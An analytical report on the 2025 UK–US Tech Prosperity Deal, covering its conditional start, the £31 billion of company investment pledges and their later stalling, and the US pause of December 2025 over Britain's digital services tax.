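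The condition also affects the timetable. The governments intended to set up a working group of ministers within six months of the date the memorandum takes effect, and to hold formal reviews within twelve months of that date and every year afterwards. Section III gives no date for the memorandum to take effect, so the governments could delay the first meeting indefinitely without missing a deadline. Many readers assumed that these periods had started at Chequers. BritishAmerican Business expected the group to meet by mid-March 2026, Britain's largest business lobby, the CBI, expected it by April, and the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *A Special Relationship Reboot?* (2025) that it would be set up "within the next 6 months".

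Either country can end the deal by giving written notice. If the two cannot agree on an end date, the deal ends 180 days after the notice. A government can more easily stop cooperating by saying that there has not been enough progress on trade, which requires no notice and lets it resume whenever it likes. Washington paused the deal in December 2025 in a dispute over several issues. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* linked the dispute partly to Britain's Digital Services Tax. In October 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still called the deal's revival "partial".

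A pause under Section III does not necessarily stop the work, because the AI institutes and research agencies had cooperated before the deal and did not need it to continue. A pause mainly affects what the deal added, such as the ministerial group, and the political support that persuades agencies to give joint projects priority.

### A deal for growth

British business groups mostly saw the deal as a way to promote growth. The CBI called the announcements "a vote of confidence in the UK's future and capabilities". *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the technology trade body techUK, listed the possible benefits: more computing power for researchers and start-ups, larger joint projects, and easier access to the American market through common standards. techUK also admitted that the governments had not yet decided which projects to run, how much to spend or who would lead them.

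The text supports this reading of the governments' aims, since it covers adoption, exports and jobs but leaves out AI safety. It gives much less reason to expect the memorandum itself to produce growth. Hogan Lovells pointed out that the memorandum provides no specific primary funding and requires no changes to trade rules, policies or laws. The governments mainly used what the firm called their "convening power" to bring companies together, so any boost to the economy would depend on what those companies build.

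The firm expected American companies to invest in and buy more British technology businesses. It also cited a warning from Britain's competition regulator that when a foreign company takes over a domestic one, any increase in innovation tends to happen in the buyer's country. Britain could therefore attract a lot of American investment while much of the resulting research takes place in the United States.

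The timing was excellent for Labour. The Action Plan had left open who would pay for Britain's AI ambitions, and it now appeared that American technology companies would, according to *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, a commentary by Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning for RUSI, a London defence think tank. The commentary called the investment a success but found it less clear what the companies had received in return. The memorandum does not make this clear either. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that the deal did not cover digital taxes and that ministers had made no guarantees to AI companies on copyright. Nothing in the text contradicts her, although the link to the trade talks gave Washington a way to bring digital taxes back into the discussion.

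### A deal to outpace China

Hogan Lovells also argued that people see China as a threat to Western leadership in every priority area of the deal, and that the document refers to security and defence throughout. The firm thought the plans for common standards and security rules came largely from a wish to help the two countries "outpace China", and could restrict some Chinese companies' opportunities in both markets.

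The Tech Prosperity Deal does not name China. The closest it comes is in the nuclear section, where the governments plan to "beat strategic competitors to market dominance". But diplomats often leave a rival's name out of such documents, and the plans for research security and secure supply chains would make little sense if the governments had no particular countries in mind. In this respect the deal continues the Atlantic Declaration.

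The Japanese deal suggests that Britain and the United States could have gone further. In it, Japan and the United States planned "rigorous enforcement" of existing measures to protect AI and other sensitive technology, and said that strengthening those measures was important. The AI part of the British deal contains nothing comparable, perhaps because Britain had already agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment screening under the Economic Prosperity Deal. The growth and China readings are also compatible, since a government that wants its companies' chips and models to become the world standard will usually want rival products to lose.

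### An unequal bargain

Critics thought the United States had got the better of the exchange. In ITPro's *'It's a strikingly unequal partnership'*, John Bates, chief executive of the software company SER Group, warned that Britain could become "a kind of AI Airstrip One for America", using George Orwell's name for Britain in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology company UST, thought the investment could compress a decade of building into a couple of years if power and planning permission allowed. But he expected British customers to become dependent on American suppliers, and summed up the exchange as "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard". According to the article, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain.

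Sackley (2025) went further in *Britain Doesn't Need a $1 Trillion Company; It Needs a Trillion-dollar System*, arguing in Tech Policy Press that Britain was "formalizing dependency". It would host American AI while American companies kept control of the models' weights, updates and safety rules. He claimed that this was "by explicit agreement", but the memorandum contains no such terms, so they would have to be in the companies' contracts. His broader point does not depend on this claim, because the companies own the models and nothing in the deal gives Britain a say in how they run them.

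Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* likewise called the deal a premature sacrifice of British control over AI. Unlike many critics, it argued that Britain had been in a fairly strong position, with good research and respected talent, and had not needed to tie itself so closely to American suppliers. It accepted that lasting access to American frontier laboratories was a real benefit, but raised concerns about American companies using British health data, such as UK Biobank's records. The memorandum does not mention Biobank or give companies access to any existing data, though the governments plan to create new scientific data sets.

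Supporters had two main answers. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank that generally favours new technology, said that AI leadership among allies "is not a zero-sum contest", because Britain would get infrastructure while the United States would get a strong research partner. She said this two days before the governments signed the text, so she was responding to the announcements, not the terms. In the ITPro article, Jim Piazza of the technology services company Ensono argued that, on both sides of the Atlantic, common standards would help sellers prove that their products comply and help buyers compare them. This would benefit British companies too, if Britain has a real part in writing the standards.

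The memorandum's terms are almost the same for both countries. Both governments plan to promote exports, either can withdraw, and neither has any obligation to the other. The text also doesn't require Britain to reduce the burdens on technology companies and digital platforms, a goal the White House said it would pursue with South Korea. But the two countries' positions are unequal, because the United States has the larger companies and the tariffs that Britain wants to reduce. Through Section III, it can use those tariffs to put pressure on British policies that affect its companies.

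Just Security considered the damage reversible. Britain could leave the memorandum in six months, but replacing American chips, cloud services and models would take far longer once public services and companies depended on them.

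## The £31 billion of investment pledges and what became of them

In September 2025 most of the American data centres that worried British critics were still only plans. Technology companies announced their investment plans around Trump's state visit, and the UK government put the total at more than £31 billion. These plans were not part of the Tech Prosperity Deal, which commits no funds, so a company that built less than it had promised would not breach the deal. For the same reason, Washington's pause of the deal in December 2025 did not formally affect any of the projects.

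By December 2026 the two most prominent projects had stalled. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April, and Microsoft reportedly pulled out of a planned supercomputer in Essex in October. Neither decision necessarily reduces the £31 billion total, because of what the government counted towards it.

### What the companies promised

Most of the pledges appear in the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, a press release from 16 September 2025, two days before the leaders signed the deal. Much of the money was for data centres full of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The industry measures a data centre's size by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW).

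| Company | Sum | Period | Site | Chips or power | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn ($30bn) | 2025–2028 | Several, including Loughton, Essex | More than 23,000 GPUs at Loughton | Reportedly left Loughton, October 2026 |
| Google | £5bn | Two years | Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire, and elsewhere | Not stated | Data centre opened, September 2025 |
| CoreWeave (AI cloud computing) | £1.5bn | Not stated | Scotland, with the British firm DataVita | Nvidia GPUs, number not stated | Announced, September 2025 |
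| Salesforce (business software) | £1.4bn ($2bn) | To 2030 | Its UK business | None stated | Announced, September 2025 |
| AI Pathfinder (British) | More than £1bn | Not stated | Northamptonshire | Not stated | Announced, September 2025 |
| BlackRock (asset manager) | £500m | Not stated | Several, including one west of London | Not stated | Announced, September 2025 |
| Scale AI | £39m | Two years | London headquarters | None stated | Announced, September 2025 |
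| Nvidia, with Nscale, CoreWeave and others | Up to £11bn, not in the total | To end of 2026 | Several | Up to 120,000 GPUs | Nscale's two main projects stalled |
| OpenAI, with Nscale and Nvidia (Stargate UK) | None given | From early 2026 | Cobalt Park, North Tyneside, and others | Up to 8,000 GPUs, possibly 31,000 later | Paused, April 2026 |
| Nscale (Loughton) | £2bn, not listed separately | Opening planned for 2027 | Loughton | 50 MW, possibly 90 MW later | No adequate grid power expected until the 2030s |
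| Blackstone (private investment) | £10bn, not in the total | Opening planned for 2028 | Cambois, near Blyth | Up to 1,100 MW | In development |

Salesforce has until 2030 to spend the money it pledged and Scale AI has until late 2027, so it is too early to say whether they have followed through. The big data centre projects had earlier deadlines.

### How the government reached £31 billion

Officials did not show their working, but the first seven sums in the table come to about £31.4 billion:

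£22bn + £5bn + £1.5bn + £1.4bn + £1bn + £0.5bn + £0.04bn ≈ £31.4bn

The government probably left Nvidia's £11 billion out of its £31 billion total. Microsoft's share of that total is 70%, which fits what its president, Brad Smith, told journalists: that its pledge was more than two-thirds of what the technology sector was announcing that week (The Verge's *Microsoft trumps Google with $30 billion investment in the UK*). With Nvidia included, the total would have been about £42 billion and Microsoft's share only just over half.

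Ministers attributed the £31 billion to "America's top technology and AI firms", but the figure includes £1 billion from AI Pathfinder, which is British. Without that pledge, the total falls to £30.4 billion.

American press reports of about $40 billion refer to the same money. Fortune (2025) converted £31 billion to $42.3 billion and called the whole package the "Tech Prosperity Deal", although the companies' plans were not part of what the governments signed. That dollar figure is easily confused with the roughly £42 billion reached by adding Nvidia's £11 billion to the £31.4 billion.

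### Salaries, old money and chips counted twice

Companies planned to spend the £31 billion over several years, although the government wrote that they had "injected" it into the UK "today". Much of the money was not for building anything.

Microsoft said in its announcement that only $15 billion (about £11 billion) of its $30 billion pledge was capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure. The other half would support its ongoing operations in Britain, including a workforce of 6,000. Smith promised "British pounds, not empty tech promises", but Microsoft would have paid most of those workers without a state visit. The pledge also covers four years starting in 2025, so Microsoft may have spent some of the money before it announced the pledge.

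Without Microsoft's operating costs, the total drops to about £20 billion. Google's £5 billion covers research and engineering as well as capital spending, and includes Google DeepMind, which Google would very likely have kept running anyway. Google gave no breakdown. CoreWeave's pledge also includes operations, and Salesforce planned to spend at least some of its money on research teams. Companies therefore probably meant to spend less than £20 billion on new buildings and machines. That would still be a lot of money for British computing, but much less than the headline figure.

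The government was more careful not to count earlier pledges. Officials counted only the new £1.5 billion of the £2.5 billion that CoreWeave had pledged over the previous year. They also left out $4 billion that Salesforce had promised in 2023, and mentioned earlier commitments from Amazon (£8 billion) and Oracle ($5 billion) without adding them to the total.

The main doubt concerns Google's £5 billion pledge, which covers the two years after the announcement. According to TechInformed, Google officially opened its Waltham Cross data centre in the week of the announcement, so it must have built most of it before there was any deal. The pledge may not include the cost of that construction. Even so, Waltham Cross was the only large data centre in the package that was clearly finished, and it did not result from the Tech Prosperity Deal.

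Chips are the easiest pledges to count twice because the announcements overlap. NVIDIA (2025) announced up to 120,000 GPUs for Britain. Up to 60,000 of these would be installed by Nscale, a British data centre company that grew out of a business serving cryptocurrency miners. Nscale's share apparently included more than 23,000 for Microsoft at Loughton and up to 31,000 for OpenAI. Adding all four figures gives about 234,000 GPUs, nearly twice the real maximum.

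Officials were right to leave Nvidia's £11 billion out of their total, since it overlaps with CoreWeave's pledge and probably with Microsoft's. ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster* reported that the sum consisted of chip orders and construction paid for by Nvidia's partners Nscale and CoreWeave, so much of "Nvidia's investment" was money other companies would pay Nvidia. RUSI did include the £11 billion, listing it beside the Microsoft and Google pledges in a package worth "over £30 billion", although those three sums alone come to £38 billion.

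### The £150 billion and £280 billion totals

On 17 September the government announced £150 billion of American investment connected with the whole state visit. About £30 billion of this, or one-fifth, was already included in the £31 billion, since the list of pledges includes Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and the other American companies from the day before. The UK government's press release, *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit*, describes the £150 billion as coming "alongside" the Tech Prosperity Deal, but adding the two figures would count that money twice.

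Most of the rest is from Blackstone, which was "aiming to invest in excess of £100 billion of assets" in Britain over ten years. An investment firm can do that by buying existing companies and buildings. BlackRock would also place its expected £7 billion in the British market for its clients. These purchases may be good for Britain, but they don't in themselves create new data centres.

According to the officials' notes, £90 billion of Blackstone's pledge was new and the other £10 billion had been announced earlier. The American pledges on the list with published values total roughly £137 billion if only Blackstone's new money is counted, and roughly £147 billion if its full £100 billion is. So the government may have included the old £10 billion in its "newly announced" total, or it may have counted something whose value it did not publish.

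The notes also mention an "overall total commercial package" of about £280 billion. This adds British investment in the United States and about £60 billion that the British government planned to spend over five years with American companies, most of them in technology and defence. The public sector already spent around £10 billion a year with these companies, so about £50 billion of the £60 billion would continue existing spending.

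The job figures are also hard to reconcile. The government promised "tens of thousands of jobs" in the title of its first press release. The next day, it expected the much larger £150 billion package to create more than 7,600. The two figures probably differ in scope. Google's projection of 8,250 jobs a year, for example, covers jobs at British businesses generally, not people Google would hire.

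### The North East AI Growth Zone

The government created an AI Growth Zone in the North East of England on the day it announced the £31 billion. The zone has two main sites. Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, was to host some of the first Stargate UK chips. Blackstone, through its company QTS, was planning a very large data centre campus at Cambois, near Blyth in Northumberland.

Ministers thought the project could bring more than 5,000 jobs and £30 billion of investment. The UK government divided the money into £10 billion that Blackstone had "already committed" and £20 billion from "future partners". James Seppala, Blackstone's European chairman, was more cautious, calling the £10 billion "projected investment" and saying "we hope" that the project would transform the region.

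The other £20 billion had even less backing. In July 2026 The Guardian reported on documents it had obtained through a freedom of information request. According to *OpenAI’s apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*, a summary of the story on the news aggregator AInauten, officials had based the £20 billion on what the site would need, not on any committed partner. A developer may reasonably estimate what it would cost to fill a site, but once ministers add that estimate to a company's actual plan, the public hears of £30 billion of investment, although at most a third of it has an investor.

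None of this £30 billion is part of the £31 billion of company pledges. The government had left Blackstone's £10 billion out of the £31 billion.

The Cambois campus may still become the most important project. Public Sector Executive gave 2028 as its opening date. In *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, the North East Combined Authority expected the zone to reach 1.1 gigawatts within six years, about twelve times as much as Nscale hoped to have at Loughton eventually. The zone's visible results have so far been modest. Serle (2026) reported for the authority, in *North East AI drive to boost local skills and business growth opportunities*, that the zone's taskforce met for the second time on 12 May 2026 and announced a package of AI and digital training for schools and workers, to which the regional mayor added £750,000.

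### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

Stargate is OpenAI's worldwide programme to build data centres for its models. In the British version, Nscale would provide the data centres and Nvidia the chips. OpenAI would use them to run its models in Britain for customers who need their data and computing to stay under British jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security bodies.

In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI promised only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first three months of 2026, with the potential to grow to 31,000 over time. This meant that it would consider buying what the facility produced. The British government said more firmly that the first phase "will see up to 8,000 NVIDIA GPUs deployed early next year". Although Stargate UK was the most famous pledge of the week, neither OpenAI nor the government put a price on it, so it added nothing to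 the £31 billion and its failure would not reduce that total.

On 9 April 2026, just after the first chips were supposed to be in use, OpenAI announced that it was pausing Stargate UK. It said it would continue to "explore" the project and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified the regulatory problem as the copyright rules on using other people's work to train AI.

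Industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Norway or Sweden. A 50 MW data centre running continuously uses 438 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a price difference of 10 pence per kilowatt-hour would add about £44 million to its annual bill. Over ten or fifteen years, the extra cost could easily lead a company to build somewhere else.

But OpenAI knew in September 2025 that British power was expensive, and the copyright rules were already in dispute, so neither explains very well why the project made sense then but not in April. Energy costs may have become a bigger concern, since Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* described them as rising, though it also suggested that wider uncertainties might be behind the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) pointed to OpenAI's finances,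 as the company was cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock market listing. This explanation fits the timing best. A company that has to save money will probably first cut projects it has only promised to explore, and high British energy prices would have made this one easier to drop.

The Guardian's documents from July also suggested that little had happened at Cobalt Park. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited the site before announcing the project. Neither OpenAI nor Nscale appeared to have met the local authorities there, though Nvidia appeared to have visited in February 2026.

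The lack of a site visit is embarrassing, but it isn't strong evidence by itself. OpenAI was going to be a customer in someone else's building, and Cobalt Park already had working data centres, so Nscale might have planned to rent space there rather than build. The lack of meetings with the local authorities is harder to excuse. Ministers had presented the project as a reason to create a growth zone, but the companies apparently never discussed it with the councils that would have to help deliver it.

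### Loughton waits for the grid

Nscale's other big project was a planned £2 billion data centre in Loughton, a town on the edge of London. It would house what ministers called the UK's largest AI supercomputer, and Microsoft would use the chips to provide Azure, its cloud service. The data centre would start at 50 MW and might later grow to 90 MW, which is as much electricity as about 315,000 typical British homes use, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

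By July 2026 it was clear that the grid could not connect Nscale's site in time for the planned opening. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* described the company as looking for other sources of power so that the site could still open in 2027. The authorities then told Nscale not to expect an adequate supply until the 2030s.

On 18 October, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that Microsoft had left the project. The newspaper gave no reason and Microsoft did not comment. Nscale did not deny the report, but said its relationship with Microsoft was still strong and blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue". The delay is the obvious explanation, since a customer that needs chips in 2027 can't wait until the 2030s for power. Microsoft had been the site's only publicly announced customer (EconoTimes,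 *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center*, 2026). Nscale told reporters that it remained committed to Loughton but was also considering other locations in Britain (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026).

Microsoft could still meet its £22 billion pledge despite leaving the Loughton project, which was small compared with the roughly £11 billion it planned to spend on British infrastructure. It could put the same money into its other UK data centres. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether it does, because the pledge combines construction with salaries and names few sites.

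Nvidia's target was for its partners to install 120,000 GPUs in Britain by the end of 2026. Loughton and Stargate UK were to hold up to about 55,000 of Nscale's 60,000 British GPUs. Without those two projects, the partners could install at most about 65,000 by the deadline, unless Nscale found space elsewhere in Britain. Part of this shortfall was foreseeable, because OpenAI had spoken only of reaching 31,000 "over time", and a data centre opening in 2027 would miss the deadline.

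Nscale did well in the same period, mostly outside Britain. It had about $51 billion of contracted revenue and was investing in Portugal. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy $45 billion of computing from it over six years, and Microsoft signed a letter of intent for a campus in West Virginia. But Nscale's flagship site in Norway was six months late, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running, so Britain's grid cannot explain all of the company's delays.

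The Guardian had raised wider doubts in March 2026, before either project lost its main customer. It described British data centre plans as "riddled" with "phantom investments", arguing that some of the money might not be new and that companies could not account for some of the jobs. At the site designated for the supercomputer, presumably Loughton, its reporters found a scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction. *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), in the trade publication Capacity, asked whether the investments were empty promises or just slow growth. Each description fits some of the projects, since Loughton was a real plan that met an obstacle, while the £20 billion from "future partners" in the North East was only ever an estimate. The reported obstacles at Cobalt Park and Loughton were energy costs, regulation and the grid, rather than the local opposition that large data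 centres often face.

### The argument over dependence

Supporters argued that the pledges would give Britain computing power it could not otherwise afford. David Hogan, a vice-president at Nvidia, told reporters that the investments would "truly make the UK an AI maker, not an AI taker", according to RTÉ. He was repeating the slogan of the government's AI plan. Critics answered that Britain would host the machines while American companies kept control and the profit.

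The supporters are right about the scale of the money. Microsoft alone planned about £11 billion of capital spending in four years. The largest British projects with a price were Nscale's at £2 billion and AI Pathfinder's at a little over £1 billion, and Nscale's needed Microsoft as a customer. But "could not afford" is too strong for a government that planned to spend £12 billion a year with American companies. Much of that money is for defence equipment and services that Britain could not easily replace, but some pays for computing, including a Met Office supercomputer programme with Microsoft. Ministers could have put more of it into machines that Britain owns, although they would have had to cut or delay other spending.

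Ownership is more mixed than either side suggests. Google owns its data centre in Hertfordshire, and Blackstone's funds are paying for Cambois. Loughton and Stargate UK would have depended on Nscale, which has its headquarters in Britain. But the Norwegian company Aker led Nscale's $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025 and took a 9.3% stake, and Nvidia and Nokia also invested (Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025)). By October 2026 Nscale was preparing to sell shares in the United States, and about 85% of its contracts were with Microsoft and Anthropic. British shareholders might get some of the profit from the buildings, but the profit from the chips and the AI models would go mainly to American companies.

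Control over how the machines run would also have been mostly American. OpenAI called Stargate UK "sovereign" because its models would run on British soil. That helps a hospital or bank that must keep its data in the country, and British courts can enforce orders more easily at a data centre in North Tyneside than at one in Texas. But hosting the models in Britain would not let a British ministry keep using one that OpenAI had decided to withdraw or change. At Loughton, Nscale would have owned the data centre and its chips, while Microsoft sold the service and dealt with the customers.

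The machines were mainly available to paying customers. OpenAI named research and public services among the intended uses of Stargate UK, but the companies did not announce a reserved share or a guaranteed price for British researchers. Isambard-AI, the publicly run supercomputer that the University of Bristol launched in July 2025, also depends on Nvidia for its chips, but no American company decides who can use it. British researchers are using it for projects that include a health model trained on National Health Service data and a language model from University College London and Bangor University.

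RUSI warned of a less visible kind of dependence, in which courting American technology companies could weaken Britain's power to regulate them. Microsoft credited its ability to invest partly to the government's work on "a more stable and open regulatory environment". Reuters' *Microsoft plans $30 billion investment for UK ahead of Trump state visit* (2025) reported that Smith also said the business climate had improved after the competition regulator dropped its opposition to a Microsoft takeover. Seven months later OpenAI named regulation as a condition for restarting Stargate UK. Companies everywhere ask for friendlier rules, and none of this shows that ministers changed a law in return. But these companies have some influence over British policy, because the government had made their projects central to its plans for growth and they had told it what kind of rules they wanted.

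Both sides of the argument assumed the companies would build the machines. At Loughton, the obstacle was a shortage of grid capacity. A supercomputer owned entirely by the British state would have needed the same grid connection, although ministers might have found a way to move it up the queue.

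## The pause of December 2025 and the piecemeal cooperation that followed

The United States paused the Tech Prosperity Deal in the second week of December 2025, less than three months after Trump and Starmer signed it. Britain's business and trade secretary, Peter Kyle, and Liz Kendall, his successor as technology secretary, visited Washington that week and discussed steel, whisky tariffs and critical minerals with the Americans. Kyle's office said afterwards that he had raised "the importance of keeping up momentum" on the UK–US deal, according to Smout's Reuters report, *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025).

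The New York Times first reported the pause, and British officials confirmed it. On 16 December Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained the decision in a post on X. He hoped work could resume after Britain made "substantial progress" on its commitments in the May trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) reproduces his statement.

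The pause did not affect the companies' pledges, but some headlines gave the impression that Washington was withholding tens of billions of dollars. The figure in TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* was the total of those pledges.

### What Washington wanted

Kratsios did not say which commitments he meant. Most public information about the American demands comes from unnamed officials, and newspapers differ in emphasis. The New York Times listed Britain's online safety rules, its Digital Services Tax and its restrictions on American food. The Financial Times put more weight on rules for food and industrial goods, according to Kaur (2025) in *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports*. It also reported that Washington wanted concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership.

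The tax had the longest history. Britain introduced it in 2020 as a stopgap until countries agreed on how to reform international tax rules, but they never did, according to Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025). The government objected that large digital companies made money from British users but paid tax on the profits elsewhere, so the tax applies to revenue instead of profit, at 2%. A company with £1 billion of taxable revenue from British users owes about £20 million, even if it reports no profit in Britain.

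Only groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from these services, and more than £25 million of it from British users, have to pay. Almost all the companies above those thresholds are American, so the White House considers the tax discriminatory, although the rules do not mention nationality. Trump's first administration threatened to retaliate when Britain introduced the tax. In August 2025, a few weeks before his state visit, Trump promised "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that kept such taxes and rules (Coates, 2026, *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*).

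British officials had looked for a compromise that spring, including making more companies pay while keeping total revenue the same, which would have reduced the American companies' share. But the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, kept the tax unchanged in her autumn Budget, and Washington paused the deal a few weeks later. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* drew attention to the sequence. The timing suggests a link, but the complaints about food and industrial goods would have existed whatever Reeves had done.

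The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. American officials had signalled that enforcement could affect the trade talks. Kirkwood thinks these rules may be even more contentious in Washington than the tax. They are probably also harder to bargain over, because ministers can adjust a tax rate or replace the revenue but would find it difficult to defend a weaker law on children's safety to British parents.

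The Americans objected to food safety rules that keep some of their farm products out of Britain. British ministers replied that the May agreement allowed more American beef into the country without lowering British standards. They also insisted they would not negotiate away digital regulation or tax.

Progress on the trade agreement was mixed. The two governments had agreed a framework on pharmaceuticals at the start of December, but talks on steel had stalled. The United States could fairly say that much of the agreement was unfinished, though it was itself responsible for some of this.

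American technology companies had complaints about British policy that dropping the tax would not have resolved. In September 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a Washington lobby group, set out its objections in CCIA's *Updated UK Barriers to U.S. Digital Service Suppliers* (2025). Besides the tax and the Online Safety Act, the list includes Britain's surveillance law, its new competition rules for digital markets, and proposed quotas or levies to support British broadcasting and audio.

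### A pause without notice

Kratsios cited Section III, which ties the start of the Tech Prosperity Deal to "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal. This let Washington withhold cooperation immediately while keeping the signed text for later. If Washington had instead given the required 180 days' notice to terminate on 16 December 2025, the deal would have ended by 14 June 2026, and the governments would have had to agree a new text to revive it.

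This also let Trump avoid abandoning a deal he had signed in person. Kratsios wrote that he looked forward to "continuing our productive collaboration" under it. A British official told the Financial Times that the Americans were engaged in "hardball negotiating" and that Britain would stand its ground.

Kratsios's version of the condition was harsher than the memorandum's. Section III refers to progress on the trade deal without specifying which side must make it, whereas Kratsios spoke only of Britain's progress on its own commitments. The United States had also made promises, including better terms for British steel. Britain could have used the same clause to complain about the stalled steel talks, though it had more to lose from a delay.

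The clause also fits some American complaints better than others. In May the governments had planned to negotiate digital trade provisions, so Washington could count slow talks as a lack of progress. But Britain had not promised to cut the Digital Services Tax. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, criticized the May agreement for this omission in *US-UK trade deal disappoints*. If the press reports of the American demands are right, Washington was using a condition about carrying out the trade agreement to obtain something the agreement did not contain.

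### Whether the deal ever took effect

Neither government appears to have announced a date on which the Tech Prosperity Deal took effect. The two deadlines in its text both run from that date.

| | If the deal took effect at signing | If it never took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial group due by | 18 March 2026 | No deadline |
| First annual review due by | 18 September 2026 | No deadline |
| Basis for the pause in the text | None | Section III |

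Agencies had started some joint projects in the autumn, and officials on both sides spoke as though the deal was already running. Kratsios hoped to "resume" work, and British officials confirmed that the United States had paused "implementation".

But the legal argument suggests that the deal had never taken effect. Section III governs when the deal starts, and the text has no procedure for suspending it afterwards. If the deal had already taken effect, Kratsios could not have relied on Section III, and the US could have formally withdrawn only by giving notice. His statement makes more sense if Washington thought the condition had never been met. The early projects do not contradict this, because agencies can work together without a memorandum in force.

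By early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the ministerial group or a formal review. This would make sense if the deadlines never started to run, but the governments could also have let them pass. Nobody could have forced either government to hold the meetings, and neither had much reason to say publicly whether the deadlines had started.

### The tax and the tariffs

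The tax looks far too valuable to give up for the deal alone. It raises about £800 million a year. The deal commits neither government to spend anything, and the US could pause it again even after Britain repealed the tax. Joint research might save money or lead to valuable discoveries, but agencies can do much of it without the deal.

The comparison is incomplete because Washington also threatened tariffs. An extra 10% tariff on £8 billion of British goods would produce £800 million in duty, as much as the tax raises. At 100%, the rate Trump threatened in June 2026, a tariff on £800 million of goods would produce the same amount. A duty equal to the price of the goods would probably stop much of the trade, and British manufacturers would suffer mainly through lost orders. Business groups warned that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’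 as Trump revives tariff threat*).

The tax and a new tariff would also fall on different people. Technology companies pay the tax to the British Treasury, though they may pass some of it on to British customers. American importers would pay the tariff to the US government, and British exporters would bear part of the cost through lower prices and lost sales. By keeping the tax, ministers would risk British manufacturers' income to collect money from companies like Google and Amazon.

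How much risk Britain should accept depends on how likely the tariff is. Suppose it would cost British exporters £8 billion a year. At a one-in-ten chance, the expected cost is £800 million a year, the same as the revenue lost by repealing the tax. A higher chance would favour repeal, but only if repeal removed the threat. If Washington then used the same threat to demand changes to the Online Safety Act, Britain would have lost the revenue and still faced the tariff.

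Trump's threats had also become harder to carry out. By the spring of 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled that tariffs he had used to push other countries into trade agreements were illegal, as the American consumer group Public Citizen (2026) noted. British exporters still could not ignore the threat, because the administration could look for authority in other trade laws. But a new tariff might take longer to impose and face its own court challenges.

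Access to American chips may matter more to Britain's AI plans than tariffs. In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries that kept digital taxes, according to Brussels Signal's *Trump threatens UK with big tariff over digital services tax* (2026). Britain's new data centres and its public supercomputer Isambard-AI depend on Nvidia's chips. Losing access to new ones would damage Britain's plans far more than losing a memorandum, although a chip ban would also hurt Nvidia and the American cloud companies operating in Britain.

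Britain has some leverage of its own. According to the CCIA, American companies sold Britain $68.5 billion of services that can be delivered digitally in 2023, and British companies sold the United States $66 billion of digitally delivered services in 2024. Although the years differ, the totals are close enough to show that both countries would lose heavily if the dispute spread to services.

### The talks of 2026

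Kyle's office had said that negotiations would continue in January. On 25 February, *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume* (Miller, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that talks on the deal had restarted, initially focusing on civil nuclear power and fusion. These were convenient starting points because the governments could make progress on them without settling anything about tax, food or online content. Talks on tax and online safety remained stalled.

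Ministers said little in public. On 20 February an MP asked for an update on the formal negotiations and whether there was a date for further talks. Six days later, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan began his reply by calling the United States a "close ally and tech partner" (Parallel Parliament).

Trump renewed the pressure on 23 April, saying he would put a "big tariff" on Britain if it did not drop its digital services tax. The Treasury replied the next day that the tax was fair and proportionate, and that Britain was still negotiating a wider economic deal with the United States (Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026)). In late June Trump widened the threat to a 100% tariff on every country with such a tax (Ingham's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (2026)).

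Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer. Before taking office, he had suggested he would support tougher enforcement of technology rules and abandon the "tech boosterism" of the Starmer years, which could have ended hope of a compromise with Washington. But days before he became prime minister, British diplomats were assuring Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Kirkwood describes Burnham's approach in office as "scattered".

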